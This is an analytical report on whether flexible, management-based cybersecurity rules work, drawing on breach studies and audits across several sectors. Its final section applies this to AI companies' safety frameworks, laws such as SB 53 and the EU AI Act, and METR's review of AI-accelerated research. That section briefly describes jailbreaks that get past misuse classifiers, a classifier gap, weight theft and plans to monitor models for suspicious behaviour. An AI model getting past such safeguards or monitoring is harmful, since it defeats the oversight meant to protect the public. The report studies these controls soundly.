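| Breaches a month at the end of 2010 | 10 | 10 |
| Total fall | 28% | 63% |

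The count fell almost four times as fast outside health and finance. Thaw nevertheless concluded that health and finance firms had better security, reasoning that their breaches fell more slowly because firms with good defences had less room to improve. On that basis he estimated that the combination of rules could be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone.

Thaw may be right, but breaches at health and finance firms would also have fallen slowly if those firms were worse at improving their security. He rules this out by assuming that both groups had equal incentives and resources, an assumption that can't be tested with breach counts. If breaches at health and finance firms had fallen faster, someone could have credited the federal rules with that too.

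The factor of four also depends on measuring the decline in number of breaches rather than in percent. The other sectors started with almost twice as many breaches a month, so the same percentage improvement would give them a steeper decline. Their count fell each month by 2.2 percent of its starting level, and the health and finance count fell by 1.1 percent, a factor of two. Thaw writes that even a factor of two would be a substantial difference. It would still measure only how fast breaches fell, which doesn't show how secure the firms were.

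Breaches in health and finance may not have been falling. If the true trend were flat, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 12 percent of the time. This also weakens Thaw's claim that flexible rules combined with notification laws worked better than flexible rules alone, because he based it on the fall in health and finance breaches after the notification laws arrived.

Reporting also changed after 2008. In 2009 Congress gave health care organisations a federal duty to report breaches, and health care accounted for 456 of the group's 810 breaches. The extra reports could have flattened the group's line even if hospitals were improving as fast as everyone else. Once firms encrypted their laptops, lost ones could also drop out of the count, as in HHS's records. Thaw also had no count of the firms in each group or of the attacks on them, and criminals may have different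 reasons to attack a bank than a university.

His interviews with security chiefs are better evidence of how the two kinds of rule might work together. He writes in The Regulatory Review's *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation* that companies under flexible rules often underfunded their own plans unless a more specific demand pushed them. Such demands got results but sometimes took resources from other security work. One security chief received an order to "encrypt all the laptops" but no extra resources to do it. These accounts support Dempsey's advice to match each type of rule to a part of the problem, while the breach counts add little support.

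### Voluntary and mandated security at hospitals

Studying only hospitals avoids comparing different kinds of organizations, such as banks and universities. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) asked whether security investments work better when hospitals make them voluntarily. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* It classified an investment as reactive if the hospital made it in response to a breach, and as proactive otherwise.

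In a version of the analysis that estimates each hospital's spending from vendors' prices, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4 percent lower risk of a breach, while reactive investment made no detectable difference. For hospitals under legal pressure to improve security, each unit of proactive investment was associated with only about a 1 percent lower risk. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than those made under pressure.

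The same figures also include a result that favours the law. Among hospitals with no security investment, those under legal pressure had a 79 percent lower risk of a breach. Extra spending may have achieved less at hospitals under legal pressure because the law had already led them to prevent the breaches that were easiest to prevent. A hospital could therefore be safer under the law even though each extra dollar bought less protection. The estimate of how much less effective the law made proactive investment is also imprecise, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Hospitals that invest before a breach may also be better managed in other ways, and a statistical correction can only partly account for this.

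The benefit of complying with rules may depend on how good a hospital's security already is. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance improved actual security where security operations were immature but made no difference where they were mature. This fits Healey's view that broad principles suit sectors with experienced security teams, and it suggests that small firms would gain most from being told what to do. However, the study relied on hospitals' own perceptions of their compliance, and the New York certificates show that organisations can be very wrong about this.

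In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) later studied a formal declaration much like New York's certificate. Hospitals attested that they had met the "meaningful use" standards of a federal programme that encouraged them to adopt electronic health records. These standards included protecting patient data. The researchers matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how breaches changed in the two groups.

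Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders.

The early gain is modest evidence in favour of attestation. It is hard to separate from the effect of the new record systems, because staff may expose data by mistake while learning a system and make fewer errors later. Hospitals also chose whether to attest, and matching them on size or type can't rule out that managers at those that did cared more about security.

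### Security technology bought for show

A regulator can check that a hospital has bought a security product more easily than it can check that staff use it well. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to detect the difference between buying security products and using them well in the records of more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, each hospital had.

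Across all hospitals, those with more security technology had a higher risk of a breach. Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches had prompted the purchases by comparing technology in one year with breaches in another, and got much the same result. Another possible explanation is that hospitals with more technology detected more of their breaches.

They then used a statistical model to divide hospitals into two groups by how their risk changed over time. In the larger group, the risk levelled off after 2006. Angst and colleagues call these hospitals "substantive" adopters, meaning that they had built security into their daily work. In the other group, the risk kept climbing, and it climbed faster at hospitals with more security technology. These hospitals are the study's "symbolic" adopters, which had bought technology largely to look responsible. By 2013, the modelled yearly risk was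 38 percentage points higher for a symbolic hospital than for a substantive one.

But nobody observed how any hospital used its technology. The model sorted hospitals by their history of breaches, so a large difference in breaches between the groups is expected. The symbolic group's other traits offer some independent support. Its hospitals tended to be smaller, older, and either for-profit or religious. The researchers had correctly predicted six of the seven traits they tested, but were wrong about teaching hospitals, which were mostly substantive.

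The symbolic group must also be small. Only 2.1 percent of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the model fits the data, at most about 6 percent of hospitals could have had a breach risk as high as 38 percent.

Another problem with the breach count is that Angst and colleagues recorded a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals belonged to systems with a shared index of patients. A single mistake at a chain's head office could add dozens of breaches to the count. As a result, they found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had found 234 using the same databases.

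The study gives some reason to doubt that a list of installed products measures security, which is a problem for any checklist that auditors enforce by looking for products. It does not show that a flexible rule would make hospitals use those products better, because all the hospitals studied were already under HIPAA's flexible rule, including the ones that bought security products for show.

### Notification laws, breaches and identity theft

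State notification laws allow a stronger comparison than Thaw's, because states adopted them in different years between 2003 and 2018. Researchers can compare the change in breaches in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that had not. This removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between states.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) compared breaches under different state notification laws from 2005 to 2019. They used records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects breach reports. The laws made no significant difference to the number of breaches or the number of records exposed. The result was the same when the researchers looked separately at hacks, employees' errors, and laws that let individuals sue.

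Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates are too imprecise to support their description of these results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning evidence of no real effect and not just a failure to find one. Their best estimate is that the laws reduced the number of breaches by 4 percent, but the margin of error runs from a 24 percent fall to a 21 percent rise. For exposed records, they treated any effect below a set threshold as too small to matter, but a law could have cut the number of records by 82 percent without reaching that threshold.

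The data may also understate the laws' effect, because a notification law applies according to where a firm's customers live, not where the firm is based. A retailer in a state with no law still had to notify its Californian customers, so many firms in the comparison group were already subject to another state's law.

Fourteen states also began publishing breach reports during the period, some in the year their law took effect. The resulting rise in known breaches could have hidden a fall in actual ones. Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis without reports from state attorneys general and still found no effect, so the change in reporting probably does not explain the result.

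Identity theft is a useful second measure because it does not depend on firms disclosing their own breaches. A notice can also help after a breach by prompting people to watch for fraudulent charges. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that notification laws had reduced identity theft in the 2000s. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a fall between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change over the full period to 2019. The laws may have helped until thieves adapted or people began ignoring notices, or the early fall may have been chance.

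These findings weaken Thaw's argument, because he attributed the fall in breaches after 2008 mainly to firms wanting to avoid notifying people. The comparison between states shows no sign of this, although it would miss national companies that improved their security everywhere at once. *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* (Thaw 2015) recommends disclosure rules only as part of a broader set of security rules, so weak results from notification laws alone would not contradict that advice.

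*Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Nate Low's interviews with more than a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and other specialists about newer federal reporting rules. The interviewees agreed that boards had become more involved, as British operators had also said of their regulations. But Low found no evidence yet that the rules had led companies to invest more in security. One security chief had won a larger budget, while another's team was spending much of its time answering auditors' questions.

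The security chiefs also told Low that companies were reporting too many incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, because nobody wanted to define which incidents were "material". A vague reporting duty can therefore inflate the breach count, whereas Britain's narrow duty kept it down.

### What a convincing test would need

A regulator could learn much more by planning the comparison before it changes a rule. If it wanted to replace a checklist with plans that firms write themselves, it would first give every firm the same definition of a reportable incident and wait a year or two for reporting habits to settle. It would then randomly choose which firms switch now and which switch three years later. Until the later group switched, both groups would face the same kinds of attackers and have the same reporting duty, so on average they would differ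 only in the rule they follow.

Regulators already have some of the procedures needed to compare breach rates under different rules. APRA assessed the firms it regulates in four successive groups, and HHS chose organisations for its audits at random.

Reported breaches are rare, which is the main obstacle to comparing rules. Suppose 2 percent of firms report a breach each year, roughly the rate among the hospitals that Angst and colleagues studied, and a new rule reduces this to 1.5 percent. A study would need about 10,800 firm-years of data under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). The nearly 5,900 hospitals could supply enough data in four years, but the 100 pipeline operators under the TSA's directive would need more than two centuries.

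The test would be practical for smaller sectors if it measured a more common outcome, such as break-ins by specialists whom the regulator hires to try the same set of attacks on every firm. If they broke into half of the firms under the checklist and 35 percent of those with their own plans, about 170 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The specialists would also know about every successful break-in, including those the firms missed. Firms might prepare for these attacks instead of real ones, so the specialists would have to vary their methods while keeping them equally difficult for both groups.

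Insurance claims could help answer the narrower question of whether a short checklist of proven controls is worth having. Cyber insurers ask applicants about controls such as multi-factor authentication and backups, and later see which customers make claims. A firm that wants its insurer to pay has a reason to report a loss it might prefer to hide from a regulator. If firms with a few particular controls consistently lost less than similar firms without them, a regulator would have grounds to require those controls and let firms choose the rest.

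A simple comparison of claims would still be misleading. Firms that install these controls are probably more careful in other ways, and their answers on an application form may be no more reliable than New York's certificates. An insurer that turns away applicants with weak security also has no claims data from them to use for comparison.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing firms whose insurance policies renew at different times. If an insurer starts requiring a control at renewal, customers who renew in January must install it 11 months before those who renew in December. The renewal date has little to do with how careful a firm is, so a difference in claims between the two groups during those months would be much better evidence that the control works.

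## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No regulator has run a planned comparison of flexible and specific rules. Setting the six regimes side by side is a weaker test, but it can show which results recur across industries. The table describes each regime when firms had the most freedom, and its last row lists later changes.

| | US pipelines (2022 directive) | Britain (from 2018) | Australian finance (from 2019) | US electricity (2008 standards) | New York finance (2017 rule) | US health care (from 2003) |
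|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule replaced | The 2021 checklist | Operators: no common law. Departments: self-graded minimum measures | Guidance | A voluntary standard | No state rule | No checklist |
| What is covered | Operator; TSA can add systems | Organisation | APRA: every asset | Utility | State, with detail left to the firm's risk assessment | HHS: all electronic patient data |
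| How much is enough | Operator proposes, TSA approves | Regulator; departments negotiate | Firm | The standards | Mostly the firm | Organisation |
| Which controls | Operator, with TSA's approval | Organisation | Firm | The standards | Mostly the firm | Organisation, apart from required safeguards |
| Who judges compliance first | Operator | Organisation | Firm | Utility | Firm | Organisation |
| Who checks | TSA inspectors | Regulators; outside reviewers for departments | An auditor the firm hires; APRA | NERC's regional bodies | State examiners, for some firms | HHS, rarely |
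| Best audit figure | None | 14% of operators had plans to close gaps | None; six common gaps | 38% of the highest-voltage substations left off lists | None | 14% of 63 organisations had an adequate risk analysis |
| Best cost figure | $75,000 a year per operator, paperwork only | £167,000 a year per organisation, added security | A$22,000 a year per firm, forecast | None | None; opponents forecast $277,000 a year per car dealer under the FTC's draft | None; $9 billion forecast for the first year of the 2025 proposal |
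| Best breach figure | None | 12 reported incidents in 2020 | None | None | None | 64,592 reported breaches in 2022 |
| Later direction | Proposal keeps plans, adds some specific duties | Wider incident reporting pending | Minimum for pension fund logins | Fixed coverage, more choice of controls | Specific controls | Specific controls proposed, then delayed |

Only Britain has figures for all three of audits, costs and breaches, and its breach figure counts disrupted services, not break-ins. Figures in the same row can also measure opposite things. In Britain, 14 percent of operators had known gaps, while in American health care 14 percent did the work properly. The table therefore cannot be used to rank the regimes, and Thaw's attempt to rank types of rule by breach counts rests on an untestable assumption. The table is still good enough to check four generalisations that the cases suggest.

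### Lists that come out too short

Firms that decide for themselves what a rule covers tend to leave out too much. Electricity is the clearest case, and Britain's digital providers are another, since many apparently never registered. The TSA can add to a pipeline operator's list of covered systems, but it has not disclosed how often it does.

Coglianese and Lazer explain why a firm might prefer not to study its risks. Suppose a company thinks a risk study has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement that saves it $1 million. The study is worth an average of $100,000 to the company, so it will pay anything less than that. But suppose the study also has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a hazard that affects only the public, which the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The study's average value is then minus $100,000, and the company is better off without it. Utilities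 had a similar incentive to leave a substation off the list when listing it meant applying the full set of controls.

Health care fits this generalisation worst. HHS gave organisations no choice about what to cover, yet most of those audited could not show that they had assessed the risks to their data. APRA's rules also covered every asset, and auditors still found incomplete registers. American meat plants had the same problem under a rule that made each plant analyse its own hazards and write a plan to control them. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, in 42 cases because the hazard analysis was incomplete. When regulators decide what must be covered, firms have one less reason to leave things off their lists, but they still have to work out what they own.

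Regulators can draw the boundary too narrowly as well. It was the Cabinet Office, not the departments, that kept outdated technology out of GovAssure.

### What outside assessors add

Outside assessors have found basic gaps in every regime where their findings are published, which is all of them except pipelines. Showing that firms' own reports missed those gaps is harder, because it requires a self-report and an outside finding on the same duty at the same firm. New York has such pairs, but its investigators mostly looked at firms that had suffered a breach. Health care organisations don't send HHS a yearly certificate that an auditor could contradict.

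British government departments fit worst. Their own answers had already implied that most of them fell short, so the reviewers mainly added detail.

Often, people inside the organisation already knew about the gap. APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026) reports that penetration tests had revealed some of the bank's login weaknesses in 2020. The Cabinet Office and HHS were also slow to follow up on problems their reviews had found. More auditing would not have helped much in these cases unless someone had also insisted on repairs.

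### A minimum of named controls

Regulators that start with flexible rules tend to add a list of controls that every firm must have. New York, the FTC and APRA have all done so, and HHS and the TSA have proposed specific duties. Electricity fits this pattern least well, because its standards began with detailed controls and later gave companies more choice, while specifying what was covered. Federal bank regulators also moved in the opposite direction when they retired their questionnaire. Britain has not yet named a control that all operators must install.

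Regulators that add specific requirements still describe their rules as flexible. Four months after setting a minimum for pension funds, APRA still called its standard principles-based in *Cyber security* (2025), on the grounds that specific controls "might become outdated or inadequate over time". Yet in an earlier letter, *Use of multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, APRA had announced a plan to review the standard and clarify which controls it expected. TSA (2024) likewise presented its proposed rule as continuing "performance-based requirements", although the rule would add detailed duties on governance and training.

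Whether regulators name a specific control or let firms choose depends mostly on whether experts agree on good practice. The control they name is nearly always multi-factor authentication, which works in much the same way at a bank, an insurer and a hospital. Denbow (2024) told Congress that "numerous paths can lead to the same security outcome". That is true of separating a pipeline's control network from its office network, where the equipment differs from site to site, but much less true of remote logins, where few experts would still defend a password alone.

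The new minimums are weak evidence that flexible rules had failed, partly because New York and the FTC borrowed from each other.

### Where the costs fall

An outcome-based rule may shift costs from exceptions and routine paperwork to writing, reviewing and inspecting plans. This happened with pipelines, where company-written plans replaced hundreds of requests to use alternative measures, though the effect on total cost is unknown.

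The generalisation barely applies elsewhere, because the other regulators do not approve every firm's plan in advance. Australian firms pay auditors instead, and New York firms pay to assemble the evidence that supports a signature. The generalisation applies least to Britain, where most of the estimated cost was for added security.

Regulators using a flexible rule can choose whether to approve firms' plans in advance. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance and the United States does not, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the Canadian agency's greater resources. Advance approval also creates queues. In 2002, officials in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans of all their meat and poultry plants. A plant in such a queue can either keep an outdated plan or change it and wait years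 for a review.

### When management-based rules should work

Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where the government cannot easily measure the result it wants, and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical solution to suit them all. The regulator must also be able to judge firms' plans, check that firms carry them out, and punish those that don't.

None of the six regulators can measure security easily, so performance standards in the strict sense were never a realistic alternative. Whether firms are too different for a checklist depends on the control. In June 2021 a TSA official told lawmakers that the coming pipeline directive would be "rather prescriptive", according to FCW's *TSA preps second pipeline cyber directive* (2021). Thirteen months later the agency's head defended the directive's replacement by saying that "every company is different",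 as ExecutiveGov reported. That argument is strong for industrial control systems and weaker for office logins. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this by suggesting that regulators apply their test to each part of a problem separately.

The regimes differ most in whether the regulator can check what firms do. After a 2018 law, the TSA increased its pipeline security staff from six to 39, to oversee about 100 major operators. The agency estimates that reviewing plans and inspecting takes 84 hours a year per operator, or 8,400 hours for all of them, which is the work of about five full-time staff. Doing the same for America's nearly 5,900 hospitals would take about 275 people, not counting those needed for medical practices, pharmacies and insurers. The TSA's proposed rule would require plans from 222 pipeline, rail and transit operators, which would take about ten people to check. Regulators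 could therefore plausibly extend plan approval from pipelines to railways, but hardly to health care.

Having many inspectors is not enough. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good.

Penalties differed too. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a firm saves $100,000 by skipping a control, a 1-in-50 chance of a $2 million penalty costs it only $40,000 on average, so it still comes out ahead. British regulators had fined nobody by 2022. APRA imposed heavier consequences, but seldom, and MinterEllison describes the Bendigo case as the first civil penalty proceeding under Australia's accountability regime for financial firms. Pipeline operators without an approved plan stayed under the old checklist,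 a penalty that applied without any investigation.

Most of the failures in the six regimes come from weak checking or weak follow-up, so they are stronger evidence against adopting flexible rules without enough inspectors than against flexible rules themselves. But a regulator short of experts must still regulate, and it can check whether a login requires a second factor far more easily than whether a hospital's risk analysis is sound. This is a practical argument for the specific controls that HHS has proposed.

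### A record that leans towards failure

Investigators write reports about companies that were breached, such as Colonial Pipeline and Medibank, not about companies whose defences held, and legislators rarely amend a rule that has caused no trouble. A record built from audits and amendments will therefore make any type of rule look worse than it is. This objection is strong against the New York settlements and the Bendigo case. It is weaker against the findings of basic gaps in health care, where HHS drew its sample at random, and in Australia, where APRA set out to have all its firms audited.

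Regulators' choices about what to publish also bias the evidence. APRA listed common weaknesses without saying what firms did well. But FERC's staff reported both, and found that most of the processes they examined met the requirements. Early audits also assess firms that are still learning how to comply. Three years after American fish processors had to start writing hazard plans, most of their plans still did not comply.

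Poor compliance can also coexist with improvement. Although nearly all the reviewed meat plants were in violation, the Department of Agriculture found Salmonella 10 to 60 percent less often than before the rule, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes, and the 47 reviewed plants were less than 1 percent of the total. The department could measure the change because it had a laboratory test for the harm it wanted to prevent. No cybersecurity regulator has such a test, so an improvement of the same size in any of the six regimes could have gone unnoticed.

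Evidence from other fields does not justify much optimism either. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that these strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

### Payment cards: poor audits under a checklist

Prescriptive rules produce bad audit results too. The best-documented example is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a list of 12 requirements for businesses that handle card data. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses businesses against the standard, reported that nearly 80 percent of businesses failed their interim assessment, which checks whether they have kept their controls in place (Verizon, 2015). Verizon put the share that passed at 48.4 percent in 2015 and 55.4 percent in 2016. Security Management's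 *Payment Problems* reports that it had fallen to 27.9 percent by 2019.

A business passes only if it meets every requirement, so the pass rate makes security look worse than it is. In 2011 only about one in five of Verizon's clients complied fully at their first assessment, but the others passed about 80 percent of the tests on average, according to Network Computing's *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports* (2011). If a business has a 95 percent chance of meeting each of 12 requirements, and the chances are independent, it has a 54 percent chance of meeting them all. At 90 percent each, the chance is 28 percent. A small drop in compliance with each requirement could therefore explain the whole fall in full compliance between 2016 and 2019.

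These businesses come from assessors' client lists, so they are not a random sample. Comparing their 27.9 percent with the 14 percent in HHS's audits also doesn't show that checklists work twice as well, because HHS was judging the quality of a single piece of analysis. The card data do show that low pass rates are not unique to flexible rules. Enforcement may also matter, since PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* explains that the body that writes the standard does not enforce it.

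Verizon also found that none of the businesses whose card breaches it investigated had been fully compliant at the time, and it treats this as a sign that compliance protects businesses. Compliance may protect them, but an investigator who already knows how the attacker got in can usually find a requirement the business had not met.

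## AI companies' safety frameworks and how far they have been kept

A safety framework is a management-based rule that an AI company writes for itself. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The frameworks deal with catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help.

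### What a framework contains

The early frameworks consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model could do a certain dangerous thing, the company would put certain protections in place. A typical framework has five parts:

- Capability thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
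- Tests show how close a model is to a threshold.
- Safeguards make a released model harder to misuse. Classifiers, which are AI models that screen questions and answers, block dangerous material. Staff and paid outsiders search for "jailbreaks", the tricks that get past them.
- Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.
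- Decision rules set out who approves further training or a release, and when the company will hold back.

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

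### One threshold from test to consequence

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that speeds up the development of AI. The company worries that every other danger could then arrive very quickly. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

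The policy illustrates doubling with a hypothetical company that, in a normal year, uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If human researchers alone would now manage only a threefold gain a year, but AI tools kept progress at its earlier ninefold, AI would be doubling the pace. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress would not have sped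 up.

If Anthropic decides it has crossed the threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. An outside expert must review its risk report if redactions would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions.

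The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument from developers that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plans for this threshold do not include a pause, but in an appendix it promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make a strong case for safety, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

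| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What is covered | Anthropic chooses the risks and writes the threshold |
| How much is enough | Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer; the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway |
| Which controls | Anthropic |
| Whether the requirement has been met | Anthropic; outsiders review some risk reports and, about once a year, whether it followed its procedures |

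The TSA can reject a pipeline operator's plan, but the outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports can only publish their objections. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they must have no financial interest in the company.

### What the laws add

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of this voluntary system into legal duties. The table shows their main terms as enacted.

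| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Minimum level of safety | None; a company must follow its own framework | None; a company must follow its own framework | The company defines acceptable risk but must not go ahead above that level |
| Who reviews | No state approval; the framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors | A new office in NYDFS | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in most cases |
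| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish frameworks that cover thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework.

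That makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company can still change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also choose which document contains the legally binding promises. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

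New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and lawmakers dropped the ban. The state's Department of Financial Services, which spent six years learning how financial firms responded to its flexible cybersecurity rule, will oversee the new law.

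The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

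The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override those laws. The order alone could not overturn SB 53, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

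### From fixed promises to public goals

Anthropic's framework, like the pipeline directive, has become more flexible. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced detailed safeguards with what its changelog calls "more outcome-focused" requirements. The company had also reviewed its first year under the framework and found several lapses, listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and could not establish a safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed at most minimal risk to its models' safety.

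These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. But it resolved the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which a regulated firm could not have done on its own. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, mainly to prevent the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that stolen weights were not the most likely route to this kind of harm, because many people could misuse a model at once through a jailbreak. The classifiers later turned out to have had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself disclosed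 the gap and revised its past assessment of the risk.

Anthropic made the largest change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 replaced the company's unilateral commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" with company plans, recommendations for the industry and a published list of safety goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments". The earlier commitment was not absolute, since the May 2025 version let the company use interim measures if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

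Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade governments or competitors to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put some future safeguards in place alone. A report by the research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

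The argument about competitors is plausible, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. The new version no longer requires a pause when competitors are moving ahead, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

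Some later changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April 2026 the oversight trust has had the power to demand an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that the system had met the goal it set, which was to match or beat all the participants in its public reward programme for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers.

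### The dispute over a factor of two

The acceleration threshold was the new policy's hardest test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised how Anthropic assessed the risk from automated R&D in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the use of staff surveys because well-calibrated answers are hard to get. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could fully automate it.

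In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

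In the policy's example, the normal yearly gain is ninefold. An acceleration factor of 1.97 would raise it to about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish those gains. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

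METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. Between August and October, Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

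The estimate is very uncertain. On a combined index of many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, but equally reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI but called that figure subjective.

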